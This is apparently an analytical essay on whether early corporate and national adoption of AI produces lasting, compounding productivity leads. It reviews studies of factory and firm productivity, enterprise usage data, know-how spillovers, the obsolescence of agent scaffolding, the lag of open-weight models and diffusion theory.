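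AI at first lowered productivity in American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on about 28,500 plants in 2021 and about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2021. The AI it covers predates ChatGPT and includes machine vision, sales forecasting and systems that predict when equipment will fail. Plants that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. Among the firms, the same difference in AI use was associated with a 1.9 percent fall in value added between 2012 and 2017, after controlling for labour and capital.

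In the J-curve model, much of the dip in productivity comes from statistics that leave out new assets. These plants also had real trouble as they reorganised production around the new systems. They held more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff.

Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI grew faster after 2017 than those that had not. One standard deviation more AI adoption was associated with 0.8 percent more employment growth and 0.3 percent more labour productivity growth over four years. At that rate, the average adopter would need more than 20 years to recover the earlier 1.9 percent loss. McElheran and colleagues do not know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how soon adoption brings gains. They also expect the later gains to be overstated because of which firms adopted and survived.

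McElheran and colleagues' most striking figure, a 44 percent loss of TFP, deserves much less weight. To separate the effect of AI from plant quality, they compared plants whose managers did and did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants without this obstacle used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI, and their labour productivity was about 6 percent lower. The method attributes that whole shortfall to the small difference in AI use, and scaling it up to a full standard deviation turns a loss of about 6 percent into a loss of roughly half. If the two groups differ in any other way that affects productivity, the estimate could be badly wrong. The researchers apply it only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, about 3 percent of their sample.

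The profits of large listed companies also show a dip and recovery. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score companies in this index of large American firms on their AI use, based on what they wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Scores ran from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). Outside the technology sector, profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a company was piloting AI than when it had none, and 12.6 points higher once it had integrated AI deeply.

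The 12.6-point gain is based on just 19 cases and on comparing each company with its own past. In a plain comparison between companies, the deep adopters outside technology had margins about 3 points lower than companies with no AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The dip is also no longer statistically significant once Yu and colleagues allow for shocks that hit a whole sector in a given year. They found no link between AI and revenue per employee, and they describe all their results as correlations. A company can also raise its margin by charging more, so these results are weak evidence that AI made the firms more productive.

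For the typical company, the gains so far are small. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025 about AI's effect on their companies' revenue and employment. The answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by 0.6 percent in 2025 and would raise it by 1.8 percent in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives gave higher figures, averaging 3 percent (*AI Survey Appendix*).

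Baslandze and colleagues think the difference reflects benefits that have yet to reach revenue. That is plausible, because the gains executives reported for 2025 were close to those their revenue forecasts implied for 2026. But the forecast revenue may not arrive, and people who have just approved a purchase may be too optimistic about it.

### What adopters build and what they rent

Babina and colleagues attribute the productivity gains at public companies to AI jobs that build organisation capital. They used job descriptions to identify work that builds it, such as writing down how the company does things or redesigning a process. Long reports that, by this measure, 58 percent of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs barely changed.

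This is the best direct support for premise 1, the claim that most of AI's value depends on complementary investment. If access to AI were enough, it should not matter whether AI staff build reusable systems or automate one task at a time. A weakness of the measure is that job descriptions record what a company wants employees to do, and a company that knows what it wants from its AI staff is probably better managed in other ways.

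Most adopters make much more modest investments. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, subscriptions, services and training made up 65 percent of AI spending at small firms and 54 percent at firms with 500 or more workers. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, or roughly $260 to $360 per employee. Across the whole sample, mean AI investment was about $8.3 million, far above the median of $35,000, because a few firms invested very large amounts.

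Baslandze and colleagues also attributed about 15 percent of the expected productivity gains to more capital per worker, compared with about half in the IT boom of the 1990s. They conclude that adopters are mostly renting intangible capital, which rivals can rent too.

However, the survey's definition of capital includes only buildings, equipment and the intangible assets that a company records in its books. Alder's new workflow and retrained sales staff would not appear there, so any benefit from them would fall into the other 85 percent. The survey therefore shows that typical adopters buy little capital, but it does not rule out that they build some themselves. Even so, a few hundred dollars per employee will not pay for much reorganisation, unless staff do most of it in working time that the company does not charge to the AI budget.

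The two studies can both be right because they look at different companies. In a survey of the field with the same title as her summary, Babina (2026) warns that some data capture the AI firms build themselves while other data capture what they outsource, and that the choice of data can change the conclusion. Counting AI specialists identifies companies that build their own systems. Alder has no such specialists, so by this measure it would look like a company that had never adopted AI. If most companies rent AI and a minority build their own, only that minority has much chance of a lasting lead.

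### Which adopters gain most

Babina reports that the productivity gains from AI were especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. If know-how speeds up its own growth, the gains should instead be largest at firms that already have a lot of organisation capital. Of the results on AI adoption so far, this one bears most directly on premise 2, and it suggests that firms that started behind are catching up.

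Suppose Alder has tidy records and good procedures, and Birch has neither. If both hire AI specialists, Birch should gain more, because the specialists can fix problems that Alder has already solved. If only Alder hires them, its lead over Birch still grows. The finding is therefore compatible with a growing gap between adopters and non-adopters, but it counts against a growing gap among adopters.

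This finding has other possible explanations. Companies with little organisation capital may have been recovering from a bad period, and those that hired AI specialists despite poor systems may have been in the middle of a wider turnaround. Organisation capital also differs from experience with AI, since a company could have excellent procedures without knowing how to supervise an AI agent.

Evidence from manufacturing supports this. AI helped older firms less, even though they usually have more accumulated know-how. The table shows what McElheran and colleagues' estimates imply for firms of three ages that used one standard deviation more AI.

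| Age of firm | Difference in value added, 2012–17 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | About 0 | +0.7% |
| 40 years | −3.4% | +0.1% |

Firms younger than about 13 years had no initial dip. Older plants lost more partly because they gave up methods that had worked. As they adopted AI, they became less likely to have shop-floor workers review performance figures or to make sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in TFP at plants more than 25 years old. That estimate is doubtful because it relies on the same comparison of managers' answers that produced the 44 percent figure. The mechanism is believable, and it resembles David's account of factories that kept their old machinery because it still worked, except that here the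 old asset was know-how and adopting AI destroyed some of it.

Companies that wait may also benefit from progress elsewhere. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. They scored each company's AI capability from its annual reports, assets and job advertisements. They measured how ready each company's field was for AI by how often patents combined AI with that field's technology. AI capability raised productivity more in ready fields and seemed to lower it in unready ones.

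Drug discovery shows why this might happen. Early attempts to find drugs with AI often failed because biomedical data were scattered or inaccessible, and no single company could fix that. Later attempts could draw on large public databases and better methods. In the Chinese data, the benefit came from progress in a company's field rather than from its moves into more promising fields. Patents from research institutions also predicted later company patents in the same area, which suggests that much of the progress started in universities and institutes. Zeng and colleagues advise companies in unready fields to wait.

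Shared progress of this kind shrinks a lead, as Kokotajlo noted in correcting his own argument, because followers benefit from it without repeating the leader's early work. But the Chinese evidence for this is weak. For a given level of AI capability, moving from the least ready field to the most ready one raised labour productivity by only 3 percent of a standard deviation. A second estimate, based on provincial AI policies, was 10 to 20 times larger, which is a reason to distrust both. The study also measures how ready a company's field was rather than how late the company adopted AI, so it is only indirect evidence for waiting to adopt.

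Spending more on AI does not seem to bring proportionate gains. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI expected larger productivity gains than firms that did not, but the amount they invested made only a modest difference. This looks more like diminishing returns than compounding, at least over a year or two.

More favourably for leaders, McElheran and colleagues found that plants without AI became more productive when other plants of the same firm used it. Their estimate of about 40 percent is again too large to take literally, but the direction of the effect matches what happened at the Indian weaving firms, where new practices spread to the firms' other plants and seldom to other companies. If know-how about AI spreads the same way, a large company can use it many times before rivals learn it, which would support premise 3.

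### The gap in use

The clearest sign of leaders pulling away comes from OpenAI, which sells AI. Its *Enterprise signals* compares OpenAI's business customers by how many output tokens (the small pieces of text a model generates) they use per active user. The top tenth of companies generated 2.6 times as many as the typical company in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. OpenAI calls the top tenth "frontier firms", but it ranks them by AI use, not productivity.

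In an April 2026 Census Bureau survey cited by Yu and colleagues, only about 20 percent of American businesses had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. OpenAI's figures therefore leave out most businesses and describe a gap among adopters, which is the relevant comparison for premise 2. The ratio more than tripled in five months.

Coding agents offer a less dramatic explanation. By June, OpenAI's coding agent Codex generated 64 percent of the tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent working through a long task produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. A company whose programmers switched to Codex in the spring would rise quickly in the ranking without having accumulated any intangible capital, and a typical company could make the same switch in the autumn.

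OpenAI also reselects the top tenth each month, much as the OECD reselected its frontier firms each year, so the same companies may not have stayed ahead. An earlier release also showed a growing gap, but it used a different cut-off, so the two series can't be joined. According to Developments Today's *Enterprise AI may be entering a new phase of inequality*, that release found that companies at the 95th percentile used 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much in April 2025.

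Some of the gap probably reflects know-how. Each week, 21 percent of active users at the leading companies use plugins, compared with 9 percent at typical companies. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) links heavy use to features that connect agents to a company's own information, tools and repeatable workflows. Alder built such connections for its quoting system, and they take work to copy. But the difference in plugin use is little more than twofold, much smaller than the difference in tokens.

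Tokens are also a poor measure of results, since a badly instructed agent may use more of them than a well-instructed one. OpenAI describes its measure as a proxy for depth of use. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, as saying that the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult" to measure. He also said that in past upheavals such as the arrival of the internet, early adopters surged ahead and the rest caught up once the gains were proven. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it benefits when companies worry about falling behind. Its claim that light users are losing therefore calls for caution, though its token counts need not be doubted for this reason.

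A companion paper covers more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reported that the paper found no significant correlation between a company's revenue per employee and how much its staff use AI. As Fortune acknowledges, the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether AI raised revenue. The result instead suggests that, in this sample, companies that were already more productive did not go on to use AI more heavily.

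### Do better firms simply adopt first?

Adopters could be pulling ahead only because well-run companies adopt AI early. There is good evidence of such selection. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found that American firms with more highly educated workers, and more workers trained in science and engineering, invested more in AI. McElheran and colleagues found that AI was more common in plants that monitored production closely. Yu and colleagues found that the link between AI and high market value in the S&P 500 is much weaker when they compare each company with its own past, and they suggest that highly valued companies are more likely to adopt AI.

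Productivity is a worse predictor of AI use. Factories that were more productive in 2019 did not use more AI in 2021, and if anything they used slightly less. This result and the revenue figures in OpenAI's companion paper suggest that early adopters differ from other firms more in their skills and management than in their past results. Skilled and well-managed firms may still have better prospects, so the problem remains.

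Selection does not easily explain the early losses in manufacturing. If better plants adopt first, AI should look more beneficial than it is, yet the estimated effect was negative. Selection could much more easily explain the later gains. Suppose AI raises productivity by 5 percent at half of its adopters and lowers it by 5 percent at the other half, so that its average effect is zero. If a fifth of the plants with lower productivity then close, the survivors show an average gain of nearly 0.6 percent, which is more than the 0.3 percent that McElheran and colleagues found.

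The results for public companies are more convincing. Babina and colleagues found no link between AI investment and productivity growth in the 2010s, when companies that are always well run should also have grown faster. They also controlled for existing productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and industry shocks, so lasting differences in company quality are an unlikely explanation. Growth could still have caused AI investment, for example if a company had a successful new product after 2018 and spent some of the profits on AI staff. AI probably did help these companies, though by less than a full point a year if some of the causation runs from growth to AI investment.

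Even a productivity gap that grew by a full percentage point a year would take more than 50 years to become as wide as the existing one between American plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

The evidence that AI advantages compound is weaker than the evidence that AI helps the firms that adopt it. Firms with little organisation capital gained more from AI, which simple selection cannot easily explain because it would favour firms that were already well organised. The results for young manufacturers point the same way, although they would not be convincing alone. On present evidence, companies that use AI well are improving faster than those that don't use it, but adopters with less to build on are improving at least as fast as other adopters.

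That judgement could soon be out of date. Babina and colleagues' productivity figures end in 2024, before companies used agents on a large scale, and OpenAI's ratio rose sharply in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could use its own records to test for a compounding lead by checking whether companies in the top tenth in January 2026 keep raising their revenue per employee faster than similar companies that became heavy users a year later. Selection could still explain any difference, because customers choose when to start.

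## How an AI lead erodes

A lead that never compounds can still last for years if the know-how behind it is hard for rivals to copy (premise 3) and loses value slowly (premise 4). Alder could still lose its lead if Birch hired the people who built Alder's system, bought a similar system from a supplier, or used AI to do much of the work of catching up. A new generation of models could also make Alder's work worthless.

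### Staff who change jobs

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI specialists from one employer to the next. For about 3,500 public companies, it identifies the firms their AI specialists came from and the share of those firms' staff who worked on AI. Companies that recruited from AI-intensive firms sold more from the same labour, capital and materials. The effect was small, as recruiting from firms with twice the share of AI staff was associated with about 0.35 percent higher sales.

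Wang and colleagues still consider this a lot, because AI specialists made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. Earlier studies found a spillover four to six times as large for IT staff, but there were about ten times as many of them, so each AI specialist seems to carry more know-how than an IT worker did. For Alder, though, the total spillover is what matters, and up to 2023 it was too small to close a substantial lead.

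The benefit also depended on where the recruits had worked. Once the researchers allowed for how much a source firm experimented, or how flat its hierarchy was, its share of AI staff no longer made a clear difference. They suggest that people in flat, experimental firms learn how to fit AI into a business as well as how to build it. But they measured flatness as employees per management level, and counted no more than 12 levels. A firm with 60,000 staff and 12 levels scores 5,000, so it counts as much flatter than a firm with 60 staff and three levels, which scores 20. The measure mostly identifies large firms, so the finding may only mean that recruits from large firms bring more useful experience.

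Better companies may also attract better recruits. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The effect remained positive, but the estimates grew so much that the researchers rely only on their direction, not their size.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, give one reason why hiring transfers only part of a lead. Much of the value of technical staff comes from knowing their own firm's routines and needs, which they can learn only by working there. If Birch hired Alder's sales manager, she would know why AI-drafted quotes go wrong but would have to learn Birch's customers and stock from scratch. She would also need colleagues who understood enough to act on her advice.

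### Suppliers that serve everyone

Suppliers can spread know-how faster than employees who change jobs, because they sell to every firm at once. *Prompts to Pipelines v3*, MacDonald's talk about coding agents, describes teams that had written their own software to coordinate several agents. In the summer of 2026, the tools they already used began to include this as a standard feature, so a late starter could get at no extra charge what early adopters had spent months building.

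It is unclear how often suppliers learn such things from their customers rather than working them out independently. Either way, this erodes an early adopter's lead only in methods that suit many firms. No supplier can offer Birch, for example, a ready-made account of how Birch's own customers order parts.

When all firms can rent the same AI, competition also affects who keeps the gains. Suppose AI saves Alder, a distributor, $10 on each quote, and the AI supplier charges $2. Alder keeps $8 while it is the only user. Once its rivals use the same AI, they can cut their prices, and most of the $8 goes to customers. If there is only one supplier, it can instead raise its fee towards $10 and take most of the saving.

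In either case Alder can remain ahead of Birch. If Alder's know-how increases its saving to $13 a quote, it has a $3 advantage whenever the two firms pay the same fee. The supplier could take that $3 only by charging Alder more than Birch, which is difficult if Alder can switch to another model.

Alder's bargaining position therefore depends on competition between suppliers. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) finds that a few firms dominate both AI models and the chips and data centres behind them. It leaves open how much of the market will go to cheap models that are good enough. Such models already put pressure on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was three points behind the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much.

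### New models and old workarounds

Early adopters spend a lot of effort working around models' weaknesses. They write long instructions, add software that checks the model's answers, and break tasks into small steps. Each improvement in models makes some of this work unnecessary.

According to *The Scaffolding Audit* (2026), 20 to 30 percent of the code that teams wrote to connect language models to other software previously handled badly formatted answers. Once developers could force a model to answer in a fixed format, new projects needed almost none of this code, but existing projects tended to keep it. Engineers add a safeguard after a failure, but nothing alerts them when the safeguard stops being useful.

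Old safeguards can also do harm. *The harness is the car* recounts that in December 2025 the software company Vercel announced it had removed 80 percent of the tools from an agent that answered questions by querying a database. The share of questions the agent answered successfully rose from 80 to 100 percent. In Vercel's published comparison, the agent took 19 steps instead of 100 and finished in 141 seconds instead of 724. The round success rates suggest a small test, but the savings in time and steps are large. Another developer had rebuilt its agent framework four times by July 2025.

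Prisma, which makes database software, also found that detailed instructions in the written procedures it gives its coding agents can help a weaker model but hinder a stronger one. Some of its procedures remain useful, however. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) goes much further and predicts that the next generation of models will replace almost all custom agent code, and that teams who treat this code as permanent will spend a year removing it.

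These cases show that some AI know-how becomes obsolete within a year or two. We can't reliably tell from them how much does, because they come from software engineers who had a striking story to tell. They also concern the layer of Alder's system closest to the model. Alder's clean parts records, its past enquiries with correct answers and its staff's habit of checking quotes should be about as useful with the next model. Jerry Liu, who co-founded the agent framework company LlamaIndex, now thinks models need less of the software his company became known for. According to Arize, he thinks the lasting advantage comes from the quality of the information a firm gives its models.

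A mixture of perishable and lasting assets loses value quickly at first and then more slowly, unlike an asset with a single rate of depreciation. Suppose workarounds that become worthless within a year make up 30 percent of the value of Alder's know-how, and the rest loses 15 percent a year. Alder then loses about 40 percent in the first year, the same as the standard rate for firm-specific resources. But after five years it still has 31 percent of the original value, compared with 8 percent if it had lost 40 percent every year. Premise 4 could therefore be false for most of what an adopter builds in its first year and still be true for a valuable remainder.

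### Catching up with AI's help

Birch may be able to repeat Alder's work at a lower cost because AI can do part of it, for instance by reading Birch's old quotes to work out the unwritten rules behind them. As models improve, a firm that starts later gets more of this help.

Suppose Alder spent $180,000 on software, documents and training for its quoting system, and $120,000 on the time managers and staff took to agree on new roles and learn to trust the results. If AI cuts the cost of the first part by 90%, Birch can catch up for $138,000, less than half of Alder's $300,000. But even if AI made the first part free, Birch would still have to spend $120,000 on the second. How much AI reduces the cost of catching up depends mostly on how much of the work is persuading and reorganising people.

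There is little direct evidence on how large that share is. The customer-support agents who improved so quickly had an assistant trained on their own employer's records, so their case is weak evidence about a late starter. Alder can use the same help to improve its own system, so cheaper work does not by itself favour Birch. It favours Birch if AI can copy a proven design more easily than it can find a better one, which is plausible because Birch can specify exactly what it wants.

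Better AI may threaten premise 3 more seriously than staff mobility does, because it would lower costs for every follower at once, while job changes spread know-how one person at a time. So far, this argument rests on reasoning about what AI can do, and there is no good record of laggards catching up this way.

### When experience holds a leader back

Birch could also overtake Alder. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) showed that a skilled firm may sensibly keep an old technology while a less skilled firm moves to a better one. The more a firm knows about its present technology, the more it gives up by switching.

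A simplified version of their model has the equation

output = quality of the technology × (0.9 − ignorance)

where ignorance measures how uncertain a firm is about the best way to use the technology. Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and the new one 1.2. Half of a firm's ignorance about the old technology carries over to the new one, and the change adds another 0.25.

| | Alder | Birch |
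|---|---|---|
| Ignorance about the old technology | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Output this year with the old technology | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Output this year with the new technology | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Choice, looking only at this year | Stay | Switch |
| Output next year | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Next year's figures assume that both firms learn from a year's use. Alder makes the better choice for this year but is behind the other firm next year.

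*Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Karp and Lee, 2000) shows that this result depends on impatience. If Alder switched, it would lose 0.10 this year but produce 0.99 instead of 0.87 next year, more than making up the loss. It would also stay slightly ahead of Birch. Karp and Lee prove that if firms value the future enough, less skilled firms never overtake in this way. The danger to Alder is therefore greatest if its managers have to meet quarterly targets or do not realise how good the new technology will become.

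In the theory presented in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993), patience does not protect a whole country's lead. The theory assumes that what one firm learns soon benefits every firm in the same country, so no single firm has a reason to bear the cost of learning a new technology.

Suppose British workers make 10 units an hour with an old technology, American workers make 3, and British wages are three times as high. A new technology lets beginners in either country make 6 units. British firms stay with the old one because 10 is more than 6. American firms adopt the new one, and at these wages each unit costs them about 45 percent less than it costs British firms. If the new technology has more room for improvement, American productivity eventually overtakes British productivity.

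Brezis and colleagues use this to explain how England overtook the Netherlands and how the United States later overtook England. They list four conditions:

- Wages in the leading country are much higher than in the challenger.
- The new technology at first looks worse than the old one to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive.

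The wage condition holds between the United States and China. A new AI model usually doesn't meet the condition that the new technology looks worse at first, since an adopter can rent it within minutes and often gets better results the same day. Overtaking is more likely when the next step requires a different kind of organisation. For example, a firm organised around people who check AI drafts could be slow to try having agents handle orders from start to finish.

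The theory also does not predict when a leader will fall. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it did not.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

Business research has studied the same question for firms that open new markets. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) identified four advantages of arriving late. Followers can benefit from the pioneer's spending without paying for it. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A shift in technology can give them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be too inflexible to respond. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) added that pioneers often acquire the wrong resources because they have to choose before anyone knows what the market will need.

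UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes later studies of first-mover advantage. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and dropped out of researchers' samples, which made going first look better than it was. William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned lower profits on average over the long term. The closest parallel to a new generation of AI models is in European mobile networks, where operators that pioneered second-generation technology had larger market shares and profits than their rivals but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived.

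These findings are evidence against a general first-mover advantage, but they apply only partly to Alder. A market pioneer has to persuade people to buy something new, while Alder sells the same parts as before and changes only how it operates. Alder therefore avoids some of the costs that ruin pioneers, though it still risks investing in the wrong system.

### Experience with the next technology

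The best reply to these arguments is that using one generation of AI also teaches a firm how to adopt the next. Cohen and Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In an experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first language. Alder has three years of corrected quotes and a set of test cases, so it can probably tell within a day whether a new model suits its business, whereas Birch would not know what to test.

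Cohen and Levinthal argue that having absorptive capacity makes it easier to build more. If they are right, premise 2 has a mechanism that survives changes in technology. They call the extreme case lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer notices promising developments, so it sees no reason to start again. If it does notice one, it has more to learn than it would have earlier, and may decide that catching up is too expensive.

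Cohen and Levinthal themselves point to a gap in the argument. The psychologist William Estes suggested that experienced learners may not learn any faster, but may just have less left to learn before they reach a given standard. Alder's lead compounds only if it learns faster. If it adopts each new model sooner only because it has less left to learn, it just has a head start. Cohen and Levinthal do not think the distinction matters for their purposes, and their statistical test cannot show which explanation is right, because it examines whether firms spend more on research where there is more to learn from outside.

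Their theory also implies that experience matters less when a technology is easy to learn. If a firm can use outside knowledge without special expertise, its earlier research gives it no advantage. AI that takes plain-language instructions and can explain its own setup is closer to that case than computers or machine tools were. They also warn that learning by doing makes people better at what they already do but doesn't give them the varied knowledge they need to do something new.

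The historical evidence that late starters stay behind is mixed. Countries that were late with one technology were usually late with the others, but chipmakers' experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next. Absorptive capacity is therefore a good reason to expect firms that avoid AI altogether to fall behind, but a weaker reason to expect a firm that starts three years late and then invests seriously to stay behind.

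### How far open-weight models trail

Followers catch up with the leading models within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until the next open release, so launch-day figures understate the usual gap.

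Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new work.

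There is no clear sign that the gap between open and closed models is about to disappear. Mozilla estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match the length of task that closed models can handle. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one test, a limitation it acknowledged, and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

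Alder's lead over Birch would survive even a gap of zero, because the two firms can already rent the same models. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a similar argument about armed forces. New methods for building models spread within weeks or months through papers and open releases, but the ability to adapt a model to a particular military problem spreads much more slowly because it depends on unwritten knowledge of the organisation.

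His own example also shows how a lead in deployment can erode from within. The American army trains officers in both combat operations and AI, but these officers have had worse promotion results than the rest of the force. If they leave, the army loses know-how that better models can't replace, even if no rival gains it.

### How well each premise holds

Premise 1, that most of AI's value depends on complementary investment, has the best support. Obsolete workarounds are consistent with it, because they were complementary investments that paid off briefly before adopters had to make new ones.

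Rivals can quickly copy or rent models, software features and general methods. They find it much harder to acquire a firm's accurate records, knowledge of its customers and shared working habits. That difficulty delays a determined follower by perhaps a few years, and AI may shorten the delay.

Premise 4 holds for a smaller part of what adopters build. The work closest to the model can lose its value within a year or two, while records, test cases and management practices can last much longer. Alder can extend its lead in time by putting more of its money into the longer-lasting assets, so whether the premise holds depends partly on what the leader chooses to build.

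Premise 5, that firms' leads add up to national leads, ranks below these because know-how also spreads abroad.

Premise 2 is the weakest. Premise 5 at least holds under conditions that some countries meet, but most of the evidence on premise 2 is against it. Learning curves flatten, leading firms tend to lose ground, and firms with little organisation capital have gained more from AI. Absorptive capacity is the best argument that experienced adopters will keep extending their lead, but nobody has yet shown that they learn faster rather than just having less left to learn.

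## What a slow lead means for strategy

Suppose the argument holds despite the doubts about its premises, and one country's early adoption of AI keeps its productivity growing faster than its rivals' for decades. That country would gradually become more powerful. How much more depends on how much faster its productivity grows, for how long, and how its rivals respond.

### From faster growth to relative power

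If two economies start equal and one grows by an extra percentage point a year, it is about 22 percent larger after 20 years and 64 percent larger after 50.

| Extra growth per year | Lead after 20 years | Lead after 50 years | Years until twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10% | 28% | 139 |
| 1 point | 22% | 64% | 70 |
| 3 points | 81% | 338% | 23 |

An extra point a year is a generous assumption. Babina and colleagues linked a gain of roughly that size to heavier AI investment at American public companies, but the assumption requires a whole country to sustain it while its rivals gain nothing similar.

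Differences of this size can still change which country is strongest. By Maddison's estimates, the American and British economies were about equal in 1870, and by 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times as large. It had grown about two percentage points a year faster, mostly because its population grew faster. Even with this lead, the United States could not dominate Britain.

Nobody has put a figure on the lead that a decisive strategic advantage would require, but the early Cold War gives some idea. In 1950 the American economy was nearly three times the size of the Soviet one. The United States had also been the only nuclear power for four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out, yet it could not dominate the Soviet Union. A country that started level with its rival and grew one percentage point faster each year would need about 105 years to build an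 economic lead as large as America's in 1950, and more than 460 years to reach the hundredfold gap in RAND's simulations.

A smaller economy can also match a larger rival's military budget by spending a larger share of its output. If two rivals with equal economies each spend 3 percent of output on their armed forces and one then grows one percentage point a year faster, the other can match its budget by spending 3.7 percent after 20 years or 4.9 percent after 50. That is expensive, but the superpowers spent a larger share for much of the Cold War.

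In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a military AI race for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or credibly threatening to annihilate it. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, since many of the systems that control them are not on a network. A productivity lead of 64 percent would be far too small to permanently disable a rival.

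### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding thinks slow economic growth of this kind decides the rise and fall of great powers. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that analysts focus too much on innovation capacity, the ability to make breakthroughs first. He gives more weight to diffusion capacity, the ability to spread a technology through the whole economy. A general-purpose technology raises growth only when ordinary firms in many industries use it, and that requires engineers, training and close links between universities and business.

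ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* gives an example from Ding's historical work. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the United States in chemical inventions, but the United States trained more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries across many industries.

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit". He sorted the indicators in a 2020 international index into innovation capacity and diffusion capacity, then averaged each country's world rankings. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. The result depends on how he sorted the indicators, and much of his other evidence is also old. His figures on cloud computing are from 2018, when more than 85 percent of American firms used it and less than half that share of Chinese firms did.

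Klaassen and McDonald (2026) share Ding's theory but reach the opposite view of China. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, they think China may be years ahead in deployment. They report that it uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, that its ports have 18 fully automated terminals, and that 72 percent of its people trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Ding had listed robots among the technologies that Chinese firms were slow to adopt, so his assessment is out of date on that point. But the Chinese state has invested heavily in robots and ports, and they are weak evidence of whether a small distributor in an inland province uses AI well. Which country leads in diffusion is therefore unsettled, even among people who agree that diffusion matters most.

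In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding uses the theory to recommend a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint that ends when one country builds AGI. In an interview excerpted in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he describes this marathon as a contest over decades with no obvious finish line. He proposed undramatic policies to the Senate, such as support for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses adopt AI.

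Ding's theory needs premise 1 (most of AI's value depends on complementary investment) and a version of premise 5 (firms' gains add up to national gains), but not premise 2. In his account, a country stays ahead because its schools and institutions keep spreading new technology, and a rival that improves its own can catch up. He also warns that the theory applies less to military power and control of supply chains.

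### What rivals can do in the meantime

A lead that takes 50 years to build gives rivals 50 years to respond.

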